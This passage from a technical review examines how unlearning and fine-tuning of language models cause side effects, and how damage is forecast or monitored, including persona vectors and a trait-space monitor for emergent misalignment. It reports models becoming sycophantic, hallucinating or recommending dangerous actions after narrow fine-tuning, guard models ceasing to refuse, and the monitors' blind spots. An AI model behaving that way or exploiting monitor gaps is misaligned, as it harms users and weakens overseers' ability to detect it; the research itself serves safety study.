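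Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 3.8% of harmless instructions before the edit and all of them afterward, judging by standard refusal phrases in its answers. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. Unlearning with a random target left the model with a similar MMLU score, 62.7%, but a refusal rate of just 4.8%. Both edits worked as unlearning, lowering accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.7% to 31.8% and 34.0%. A developer who relied on MMLU and the shift on Wikipedia text could have missed the refusals.

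Removing the refusal direction from the forget set's activations had the opposite effect, reducing refusals of *harmful* instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. That edit also lowered the MMLU score by almost nine points, so testing on a general benchmark would have given some warning.

The penalty applied to Wikipedia text, but the failures appeared on instructions. A distance measured on harmless instructions might have revealed the change, but the reported results of the refusal experiment cover only behaviour.

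Some of the induced changes were improvements. An edit using a direction derived from worked examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's zero-shot score on school mathematics from 10.1% to 47.2%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 points.

Dang and colleagues chose these directions deliberately, so the experiments show that such unlearning can have these effects, but not that it usually does. A random target seems safer, since by their bound a uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of less than 0.05 with any given concept at least 98.8% of the time. But RMU's standard recipe doesn't choose directions uniformly, because it draws every entry of the target between 0 and 1. The targets therefore share a large common component, and any two have a cosine of about 0.75. If that component affected some behaviour, changing the random seed would do little to avoid the effect.

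A random target also did serious harm in one of their runs. Mistral-7B correctly labelled 89.8% of a set of positive film reviews before unlearning and 6.1% afterwards. The drop came mostly from invalid answers, with 93.2% of its answers being neither "positive" nor "negative". In another random-target run, tested on negative reviews, only 0.5% of answers were invalid. The two models scored almost equally badly on the hazardous questions, at 25.3% and 25.5%, so a developer could not have used those scores to tell which model had the side effect. Their MMLU scores differed more, at 51.3% for the damaged model and 55.9% for the other, compared with 59.6% originally, but a developer would not have known from either score to test film reviews.

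## Forecasting which knowledge an edit will damage

A developer who knew that unlearning hazardous biology might make a model worse at interpreting film reviews would test for it. Researchers have tried to provide such warnings in two ways. One is to compare other texts with the forget set before the edit, assuming that the model will get worse on those that resemble it. The other is to run a broad collection of texts through the original and edited models and find the subjects on which their activations differ. The second method works only after the edit, but it can still help the developer choose what to test.

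### Why damage gathers near the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out the pattern for linear regression, where the prediction for an input *x* is $x^\top\theta$. Suppose a developer unlearns one example, $x_f$ with label $y_f$, by gradient ascent. Each step adds $2\eta e\,x_f$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e$ is the current error on that example (its prediction minus $y_f$). The weights only ever move along $x_f$, so the prediction for another example $x_q$ changes in proportion to the dot product $x_q^\top x_f$. The error on the forgotten example grows by a factor of $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ at each step. After *T* steps, the prediction for $x_q$ has moved by

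$$\frac{x_q^\top x_f}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\Big[(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T - 1\Big]\,e_f ,$$

where $e_f$ is the original error on the forgotten example. Compared with a retrained model, the expected squared error on $x_q$ rises by roughly a constant times $(x_q^\top x_f)^2$. Among vectors of equal length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the forgotten one therefore suffers 16 times as much as an example with a similarity of 0.2.

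Dolgova and Stich prove a related result for logistic regression with random labels on the forget set, where damage depends on how much of $x_q$ lies in the span of the forgotten examples (all their weighted sums). Ordinary training on the whole retain set can make predictions on the retained examples match the retrained model's again, but it generally doesn't do this for new inputs with a component in that span. A developer who checks only the retained training texts could therefore see no damage even though the model fails on new texts about the same subject.

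The proofs treat the features as fixed, whereas unlearning a neural network changes them. Dolgova and Stich therefore tested the idea on an image classifier that had to forget half of its pictures of couches. After gradient ascent, its accuracy was 1.3 points below a retrained network's on all retained training images, but 33.1 points below on the retained couches. With influence unlearning, another method, the gap was only 0.3 points overall but 25.0 on the retained couches. When they sorted images by how closely their activations resembled those of the forgotten couches, the most similar images had the largest gaps. The risk to other couches could be guessed without activations, but the sorting also covers pictures from other classes.

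The pattern can reverse on images that the network trains on again after the edit. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) had a network forget 5,000 random images and matched each one to its nearest neighbour, the most similar retained image of the same class. Their baseline method resets the weights that matter most to the forgotten images, then fine-tunes on the retained ones. Accuracy was 0.49 points below a retrained network's on the whole retain set and 0.31 points below on the nearest neighbours. The neighbours also lost less in nine of the ten other settings.

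Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these neighbours are typical pictures, which a network relearns easily from the many others like them. The result is compatible with the theory because fine-tuning included the neighbours themselves. In addition, the forget set was a random eighth of the training data, so most retained pictures probably had a forgotten one nearby, which left little contrast to measure.

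### A forecast from the texts alone

Su and colleagues made this kind of forecast for language models. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject areas and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each area. They unlearned each set from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own output probabilities.

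In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other texts from the same area and least on texts from other areas. Accuracy, measured only for Llama with gradient ascent, fell in the same order, but the drop was only 0.7 points larger on texts from the same area than on texts from other areas. The size of the perplexity increase also depended heavily on the unlearning method. On the forget set, the perplexity ratio reached 12.85 for Qwen with gradient ascent but never exceeded 1.65 with NPO or UNDIAL.

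The forecast concerns how much of the forgetting leaks to a second set of texts. If $r_f$ is the perplexity ratio on the forget set and $r_e$ the ratio on the other texts, the quantity to predict is

$$\rho = \frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}.$$

A value of 0 means no leak, and 1 means that the other texts were damaged as much as the forget set. For Llama with gradient ascent, the average ratios (5.20, 3.80 and 2.42) give about 0.81 for the same area and 0.54 for other areas. Dividing by the forget-set change removes the effect of how strongly the developer applied unlearning, so the forecast gives relative damage, not absolute damage.

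For every pair of text sets, Su and colleagues computed 80 features, such as text length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the sets' average embeddings. The embeddings came from MiniLM, a small separate text-embedding model, so a pair's features are the same whether the developer plans to edit Llama or Qwen. The study tests whether similarity between texts forecasts damage. It does not test whether the edited model's own representations do.

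Su and colleagues trained three kinds of regression on these features. They cross-validated on nine subject areas, leaving out one at a time, and kept the tenth for a final test. The table shows whichever regression did best in cross-validation, with its fit there and on the tenth area.

| Model and method | $R^2$ in cross-validation | $R^2$ on the final area |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 |
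| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The paper highlights the regression that did best of the three on the final area, with values from 0.58 to 0.89. A developer wouldn't know in advance which regression would do best. Even the lower figures are respectable for a forecast that uses no data from after the edit, though the final test covers only one area with ten forget sets.

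Some of the fit may come from distinctions that are easy to predict. The pairs appear to include texts from the same area as the forget set, and a developer could predict from the labels alone that those will be damaged more. Cross-validation holds out the forget set's area but, as far as the description shows, not the texts used to measure damage. Some areas were damaged more than others whatever the model had to forget, so a regression could learn which texts are generally prone to damage. Testing it on new forget sets and new evaluation texts together would remove that advantage.

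The distance between average embeddings was the strongest single feature. Forecasts that used only this distance and the other measures of the two averages' positions had rank correlations with the damage to Llama of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. With all 80 features, the correlations were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. But elsewhere the paper reports a best rank correlation for UNDIAL of 0.86 to 0.90 on both models, under what it describes as the same protocol. It doesn't explain the difference, so it's unclear how well the forecasts rank the pairs.

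Forecasting this way first requires dozens of unlearning runs to train the regression, and Su and colleagues repeated this process for each model and unlearning method. For a single deletion, unlearning the data and testing the result would take less compute. The forecast could save compute for a company that expects hundreds of deletion requests for the same model.

### Forget sets with scattered activations

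A model's activations may help predict how much damage an edit will do, though not where. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations near the end of the network for each question in a forget set and computed their variance. Across topics, higher variance was associated with worse performance on other material after unlearning (correlation −0.714).

Two other candidates failed to predict the damage. The model's confidence on the forget set had a correlation of −0.021 with lost utility, and similarity between the training gradients for the forget set and for MMLU questions had a correlation of −0.020 with the drop in MMLU score. The second result is surprising, because overlapping gradients are the reason that unlearning facts about Paris also affects what the model knows about Madrid. Averaging over all of MMLU may hide the effect.

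The main experiments in *UPCORE* use only six forget topics, and with so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as −0.714 about one time in ten. Patil and colleagues' intervention is more convincing than this correlation. They removed the 10% of questions whose activations were the greatest outliers, unlearned the rest, and compared the result with unlearning a random subset of the same size. The table shows the results for short factual questions after ten rounds of gradient ascent. Its first three columns show how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones.

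| Questions unlearned | Forget set | Related facts | Real-world facts | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.872 | 0.433 |
| All | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.446 | 0.182 |
| Random subset | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.211 |
| Outliers removed | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

The model still forgot the outliers, scoring 0.053 on them, down from 1.00, although they weren't in the unlearning data. Leaving them out preserved much more overall utility than leaving out questions at random, so the choice of questions mattered as well as their number. Performance on related facts still dropped badly in every case.

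Whether variance itself causes the damage is less certain. Removing more questions lowered the variance almost in proportion, but the balance between forgetting and utility improved most when 10% were removed, dipped at 20% and changed little beyond 30%. Patil and colleagues attribute this to weaker forgetting with less training data, which may offset the gain in utility. Two other standard methods for finding outliers also gave improvements, but smaller ones.

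### Losses that a fixed benchmark misses

A forecast can look wrong because the benchmark contains no questions on the damaged material. Ko and colleagues found this when they used three methods other than RMU to unlearn 50 harmful exchanges from Mistral-7B. They then asked 161 harmless questions built around keywords from the harmful texts, and the original model never received the lowest grade on them.

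| Method | Lowest grade on keyword questions | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 75.2% | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers (LLMU) | 38.5% | 0.535 | 0.512 |
| NPO with training on retained data | 31.7% | 0.535 | 0.536 |

After NPO, the model failed almost a third of the keyword questions while its MMLU score rose slightly. All three models also improved on TruthfulQA, but their retain set came from that benchmark.

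The keyword questions are a crude forecast made without activations or embeddings. A forecast based on representations should find damage that these questions would miss.

Damage can be hard to repair even after it has been found. Ko and colleagues trained the LLMU model on the questions it had failed. One version of the training eliminated the lowest grades on the keyword questions but raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 90%. With plain training on good answers, the rate rose to only 10%, but a new search then found more prompts, and the model received the lowest grade on 65.5% of them.

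They also tried adding known failures to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but the share of keyword questions given the lowest grade fell from 38.5% to 8.1%, then rose to 65.2% and fell to 27.6% in the next two rounds. Protecting knowledge that was damaged in one round evidently doesn't keep other knowledge from being damaged in the next. Ko and colleagues argue for predicting which knowledge is at risk and protecting it during training.

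### Finding the features that shrank

Kassem and colleagues built MNEME to find an edit's side effects by comparing the original model with the edited one. They call this prediction in their title, but the method needs the edited model. Its advantage is that it requires neither the data used for the edit nor a list of subjects to check.

The first step is to run about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and record the activations at layer 14. Kassem and colleagues then train a crosscoder, a small network that describes both models' activations with one shared list of features. For each token, it receives the two activation vectors $a$ and $a'$ side by side and produces a code $z$ in which nearly all the entries are zero. Two separate tables of directions, $D$ and $D'$, turn this code back into estimates of the original and edited activations. Training minimises the total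 reconstruction error,

$$\lVert a - zD\rVert^2 + \lVert a' - zD'\rVert^2,$$

plus a small term that keeps features from falling out of use. There are roughly 100,000 features, of which about 100 are active on a typical token. Because one code has to serve both models, feature number 500 means the same thing in each, and its two directions can be compared.

The next step is to find the features that grew or shrank. If a feature's direction is long in the original model's table and short in the edited model's, the edit has probably suppressed it. Kassem and colleagues used these lengths in their unlearning experiments. In other experiments, they removed one feature at a time and calculated how much of it would restore each model's reconstruction.

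A large language model then reads the texts that activate each changed feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "terms related to chemistry". A further step shortens the description to a label and matches it to the closest MMLU subject. The researchers compare the resulting list of subjects that the edit may have damaged with the subjects whose scores fell.

For RMU unlearning, the main score is the share of declining subjects that appear on MNEME's list. In one baseline, subjects were selected by coin flips, and in another, GPT-4o predicted which subjects the edit would affect.

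| Edited model | MNEME | Coin flips | GPT-4o's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 96% | 47% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B | 88% | 47% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 47% | 45% |

This score, which Kassem and colleagues call accuracy, is recall, because their formula divides by the number of subjects that declined. A list that named every MMLU subject would score 100%. They don't report precision, the share of listed subjects that declined, for these three models. With 100,000 features drawn from general text, MNEME could easily find a shrunken feature for most subjects, so high recall alone is weak evidence that it located the damage.

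The outcome is noisy too. Zephyr's virology score fell by 27 points and its computer-security score by 21, but its tenth-largest decline, in jurisprudence, was only 2.8 points, or three questions out of 108. If declines this small count as damage, part of the list that MNEME has to match may be due to chance.

Kassem and colleagues do report precision for a Qwen model fine-tuned to write insecure code. On MMLU-Pro subjects, MNEME had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 63.0%. Its reported accuracy is 92.2%, but by the paper's formula accuracy should equal recall, so these numbers can't all be right. The same table lists a precision of 100% for the coin-flip baseline, which is possible only if every subject it picked had declined. If all the candidate subjects declined, every method would have 100% precision, so precision couldn't be used to compare them and MNEME's 91.5% would be wrong.

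Other figures differ between parts of the paper. The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 95%. For unlearning, the introduction gives 95% and the results give up to 96% or 98%. For harmless fine-tuning, the figure is 85% in the introduction and 92.9% in the results. For the harmful behaviour that followed training on insecure code, it is 50% in the introduction and 68.2% in the results. For Zephyr, the text gives 98% and the chart shows 88%. GPT-4o's guess scored 94.1% on harmless fine-tuning, slightly better than MNEME.

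Kassem and colleagues also didn't compare MNEME with a forecast based on the models' outputs. Anyone running 200 million tokens through both models could make one without training a crosscoder, by recording how much each text's perplexity changed and grouping the texts by subject. MNEME would be worth the extra computation if its features identified damage that the perplexity changes did not. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

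### Removing the disturbance from a finished edit

If a model loses capability because its retained activations move, reducing that movement should restore some of the capability. *SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that had already been through unlearning.

Their method works on one weight matrix at a time. It subtracts the original weights from the edited ones to get the update $\Delta$. It then runs a small sample of retained texts, 128 by default, through the original model and collects the inputs to that matrix in a table $X$. With the inputs held fixed, $X\Delta$ is the activation shift that the update causes in the matrix's output on those texts. The method replaces $\Delta$ with the matrix $T$ that minimises

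$$\lVert T - \Delta\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\lVert XT\rVert_F^2 .$$

The first term keeps the new update close to the old one, and the second penalises the shift on retained texts. The solution divides the old update's component along each main direction of the retained inputs by $1+\lambda\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the size of the inputs along that direction. With $\lambda = 5$ and $\sigma_i = 1$, one sixth of the component remains. Components outside these directions do not change. The method then scales the whole update up or down until the model forgets roughly as much as it did with the old update.

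Zhang and colleagues applied this to six unlearning methods, three sizes of Llama model and three sizes of forget set, using questions about invented authors. They scored how much of the stored answers a model could still reproduce. The average score rose from 0.587 to 0.741 on retained questions and fell from 0.127 to 0.123 on forgotten ones, so the improvement did not come from weaker forgetting. The main exception was RMU, whose score on retained questions fell by up to 0.007 in three of its nine settings.

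The gain on broader abilities was smaller, with a combined utility score rising from 0.609 to 0.623, so most of the benefit on the author questions may be limited to material like the 128 sample texts. Repairing Zephyr-7B models that had unlearned hazardous computer-security knowledge raised average MMLU accuracy from 49.6% to 52.1%. For RMU, MMLU accuracy rose from 51.1% to 57.0%, but accuracy on the hazardous questions also rose, from 26.1% to 27.9%.

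Zhang and colleagues also ran the procedure with $\lambda = 0$, which leaves out the removal step. In the smallest Llama model, after a weighted form of gradient ascent, retention was 0.629 without removal and 0.734 with it. This supports their explanation, since rescaling alone did almost nothing. For RMU, retention was 0.706 without removal and 0.709 with it, but there was little to repair, since the model scored 0.736 before unlearning.

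This is stronger evidence than a correlation between distance and damage, because the researchers changed the part of the update that disturbs retained activations, and retention improved at about the same level of forgetting. But less disturbance was not always better. When they protected every direction found in the sample instead of only the main ones, retention after weighted gradient ascent fell to 0.607, below the score with no removal. They suggest that including the minor directions constrains the update too much.

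The experiment also doesn't show that activation shift predicts damage better than KL divergence does, because reducing the shift on retained texts will usually also bring the outputs closer to the original model's. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a control that shrinks the update by the same amount along random directions before restoring the level of forgetting. This would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing directions from the retained activations.

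## Studies of safety and character after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can keep its skills and still behave worse, for example by giving dangerous advice or complying with requests that the original model refused. Total distance is poorly suited to predicting this, because the same amount of movement could make a model more cautious or more reckless. Several research groups have therefore measured movement along a direction that represents a particular trait, such as harmlessness.

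### From total distance to a named direction

To find such a direction, a researcher records the original model's activations in two conditions, one in which it shows the trait and one in which it doesn't. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the average activations in the two conditions, the direction is

$$d = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert_2}.$$

The shift along the trait direction $d$ is $(\bar y - \bar x)^\top d$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the original and edited models' average activations on the reference inputs. It is positive if the edited model has moved towards the trait and negative if it has moved away, a difference that the total distances do not measure.

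In the two-neuron example, contrasting true statements with false ones gives the direction (0, 1). The shift along this direction is 0 for edit A, which does no harm, and 1 for edit B, which breaks the readout, whereas the plain L2 shift is the same for both. But like mean PCA distance, the shift along (0, 1) does not detect edits C and D, which leave the average activation unchanged.

### Persona vectors

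Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the search for such directions. Given a trait's name and description, a pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, then subtracts the average activations for one behaviour from those for the other. The main traits were evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Adding a vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the model generated its answer produced the matching behaviour, so the vectors causally influence the traits.

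The researchers then built training sets meant to induce the traits. One contained wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and models trained on it became more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Across the fine-tuned models, the shift along a trait's vector correlated strongly with the change in that trait, whether or not the training set was designed to cause it. However, some sets came in versions with correct answers and versions with mistakes, so a developer could have predicted part of the difference between models just by knowing which version each was trained on.

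The researchers also used the vectors to predict, before any training, how a dataset would change a trait. They compared activations on a training set's responses with activations on the model's own responses, and measured the difference along a persona vector. They scored a large collection of real conversations this way, then trained models on the highest-scoring samples, the lowest-scoring samples, or a random selection. High-scoring samples raised the trait more than random ones, and low-scoring samples usually had the opposite effect. The method also flagged samples that a language-model judge had missed, such as confident answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the prediction uses nothing from the edited model and the researchers tested it by changing the training data.

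A vector named after one trait may affect others. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a method that adds the unwanted persona vector during training, so that the model has less need to acquire the trait itself. The method mostly made the models safer, except for a Llama model trained with the sycophancy vector. The paper concludes that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

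### A monitor for emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to code.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to detect emergent misalignment during training. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and paired every prompt with 30 questions. They derived each trait's direction from the original model's activations at the last token before its answer.

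They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded its shift along the seven directions. A regression used these seven shifts to predict the rate of misaligned answers. GPT-4o determined the true rate by grading the model's answers to a standard set of questions, and they called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% were misaligned. They fitted a separate regression for each model on four training sets and tested it on three others. The tests covered 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

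| Input to the monitor | Regression | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait directions | linear (ridge) | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Length of the average activation shift | random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Persona vector for "evil" | linear (ridge) | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | linear (ridge) | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
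| Training loss | random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

With the same number of false alarms, the total shift missed 52 dangerous checkpoints and the seven-trait monitor missed four. The choice of traits also mattered. Seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The persona vector, a single named direction, missed few dangerous checkpoints but raised many false alarms, and its AUC was slightly lower than that of total shift. The advantage of the seven traits depended on the random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit combinations that a linear formula can't. With linear regression, the seven traits ranked checkpoints slightly worse than total shift did with a random forest.

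The false-alarm rate is low partly because one of the three training sets used in the test was easy. It contained number sequences with sinister associations and was meant to cause misalignment, but it didn't, and the models trained on it barely moved. Its 12 runs produced 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other runs produced all five false alarms, which is about 5% of their 95 safe checkpoints.

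#### The same questions with safe and dangerous answers

A further experiment tested whether the monitor responds to harmful content or to fine-tuning in general. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on questions about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous answers or harmless ones written by GPT-4o. After training on the dangerous answers, 7.4% to 26.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.46% after training on the harmless ones.

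The harmless training moved Llama 72% as far in the seven-trait space as dangerous training did, but the monitor's predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. For Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Across all these runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. These results are the clearest evidence that the pattern of movement carries information about harm beyond what its length provides.

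The trait names shouldn't be taken too literally, because most of the drift ran along one axis, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on correct school mathematics moved the model along almost the same axis as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The traits most useful for prediction also differed between models.

#### How much warning it gives

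Across 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised its alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It therefore tests the model's present condition rather than forecasting misalignment. It takes less work than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint, because it only requires reading activations on 115 prompts.

The monitor first has to be calibrated on graded runs, and the calibration doesn't always transfer. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the monitor missed more than 21% of dangerous checkpoints, although it still ranked checkpoints well. Full fine-tuning reached its maximum drift within ten steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, so the same amount of drift no longer indicated the same level of danger. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous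 checkpoint. Recalibrating on the larger model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%.

The comparison doesn't include an output distance such as KL divergence, which tracked forgetting best in *RL's Razor*. Recording next-token probabilities on the same 115 prompts would have been an easy way to add one. The results therefore show that named directions can outperform total activation shift, but not that they outperform a behavioural metric that takes similar effort to compute.

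### Do the two studies of emergent misalignment conflict?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. They report that representational drift oscillated throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

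Their drift measure uses the weights of the LoRA matrices, however, and not activations. If $v_t$ is a vector of these weights at step *t*, the measure is

$$\cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big).$$

The measure of how the weights change direction during training is −1 when they move in a straight line and +1 when they reverse direction. An earlier study found a sudden turn at the onset of emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues found one spike in the measure, around step 200 of the first risky phase, but it didn't coincide with a rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later phases.

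A model could move steadily towards misalignment and score −1 throughout, while its shift along a harmlessness direction kept growing. The two LoRA matrices can also change without affecting the model, which uses only their product. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves every activation unchanged.

The studies measured behaviour in much the same way, by counting answers that a GPT-4o model scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Their results don't conflict, because the studies used different models (one of 14 billion parameters against four of 7 to 9 billion) and, more importantly, defined drift differently. The oscillation is evidence against using turns in the LoRA weights as a warning sign, but it has little bearing on activation shifts along trait directions.

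Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers, written by GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were made similar, the model could be misaligned again. This matters for the monitor because GPT-4o also wrote the harmless sports answers in the trait-space experiment, so a difference in length could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of training.

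A direct test would be to use the trait monitor throughout the cycle of risky, safe and risky training. The monitor might well fail, since Nghiem and colleagues found that one calibrated on a clean model didn't work on a model that was already misaligned when training began. Recalibrating it didn't give an acceptable balance of misses and false alarms.

### Refusal rates that cannot fall any further

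*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which representations changed but the main behavioural score did not. Persistent homology treats the activations for a set of prompts as a cloud of points. It joins every pair of points closer than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records the distances at which clusters merge and loops appear and fill in. The resulting list describes the cloud's shape at every scale.

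The method ignores translation and rotation, as Procrustes distance does, because it uses only the distances between points. In the two-neuron example, edits A, B and D leave the record unchanged. Edit C changes it slightly, because the true and false statements in each language merge at a distance of 0 instead of 0.2.

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned four models on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture of both, and tracked the models' activations on 750 prompts. Most of the reorganization in these activations happened early in training. In three of the models (TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B), the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed between about 2% and 3% throughout.

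These three were base models that had never learned to refuse, so their refusal rates could not fall. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, had already been instruction-tuned, and its refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data. The base models' outputs still changed during fine-tuning, as Malhotra and colleagues found by computing the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the next-token probabilities of successive checkpoints. The reorganization was fastest at the same time as the change in outputs or slightly before it.

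The refusal rate was therefore too coarse to detect a change that a finer behavioural metric picked up. The study doesn't link the shape of the cloud to any harm, so it gives no reason to prefer persistent homology to the output divergence as a warning sign.

### Guard models after harmless training

A guard model is a classifier that screens requests before they reach another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. They measured displacement within 32 directions chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and CKA similarity to the original model. They also computed a class separation score, which divides the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by the spread within the two groups.

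| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Displacement | CKA | Separation before | Separation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 48.6 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% | 15% | 46.0 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 17.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.01 |

The table doesn't support Hossain and colleagues' conclusion that CKA and class separation predict safety more reliably than displacement does. CKA is 0.83 for both the model whose refusals fell and the one whose refusals rose, and WildGuard's class separation improved slightly while its refusals nearly disappeared. Displacement is no better a predictor, since safety changed in opposite directions in the two models that moved furthest.

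The behavioural measure is weak as well. It counts refusal phrases in the answers to 20 prompts, so LlamaGuard's rise from 5% to 15% is a difference of two answers. It counted 90% of the unmodified LlamaGuard's answers as neither refusal nor compliance, which suggests that the phrase list doesn't suit a model built to classify requests.

Granite Guardian's CKA, class separation and cosine similarity to the original are all 0.00 after fine-tuning. They would have the same values if the fine-tuned model returned a vector of zeros for every prompt, so their agreement may reflect a numerical failure. Researchers would need to rule that out before treating the collapse as typical of harmless fine-tuning.

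The more useful evidence comes from an intervention in which Hossain and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty on movement in the 32 safety directions. Granite Guardian then refused 75% of the harmful prompts. This suggests that movement in those directions contributed to the failure, although a control that penalised an equal number of random directions would strengthen the case. The model's CKA also returned to 0.98, but that is partly a result of the penalty.

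For WildGuard, two behavioural tests gave conflicting results about the repaired model. It refused 20% of the 20 prompts, compared with 35% for the original. In a larger set of attacks judged by LlamaGuard-3, 3.6% succeeded against the repaired model, compared with 9.2% against the original and 17.1% after fine-tuning without the penalty. The repaired model was safer than the original by the second test, even though its CKA with the original was 0.86. Keeping a model close to the original is a sensible aim only to the extent that the original was safe.

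### Harmless training in nine languages

The relation between displacement and refusal can reverse between model families. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests and counted how often the models complied.

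Llama-3.2-1B complied with 34.5% of the English requests before fine-tuning, 38.4% after training in English and 50.5% after training in Hindi. But after training in Hindi, its compliance with the same requests in Hindi fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. A developer who tested only one language would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Scores on a short version of MMLU, a test of general ability, had no consistent relation to compliance across the six models.

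To look for an internal sign of changes in compliance, Hawkins and colleagues computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, about 80% of the way through each network. Their displacement score measures how far fine-tuning moved this difference, after PCA reduced it to two dimensions. In both Llama models, the smallest displacements went with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small displacements went with more refusals, and larger ones with compliance close to the original level. The two smallest remaining models showed no consistent relation.

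English training produced the largest displacement in five of the six models, but it often changed compliance the least. An alarm based on displacement would have flagged the English-trained models first and missed some of the models whose compliance had changed most.

A simpler explanation for this pattern may be the choice of origin. Hawkins and colleagues measure displacement from the origin of the two-dimensional space, and PCA normally subtracts the average first. If theirs did, the origin is the average fine-tuned model, not the original model. Eight of the nine versions are in languages other than English, so English-trained models could lie far from that average just because they differ from the rest. Recomputing the distances from the original model's position would show whether this explains the pattern.

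### A causal check on refusal

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations to test whether drift causes refusal or is only correlated with it. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble MNEME's crosscoder but describe the activations of a single model. The autoencoders represent each activation as a sum of 100 features from a list of 65,536.

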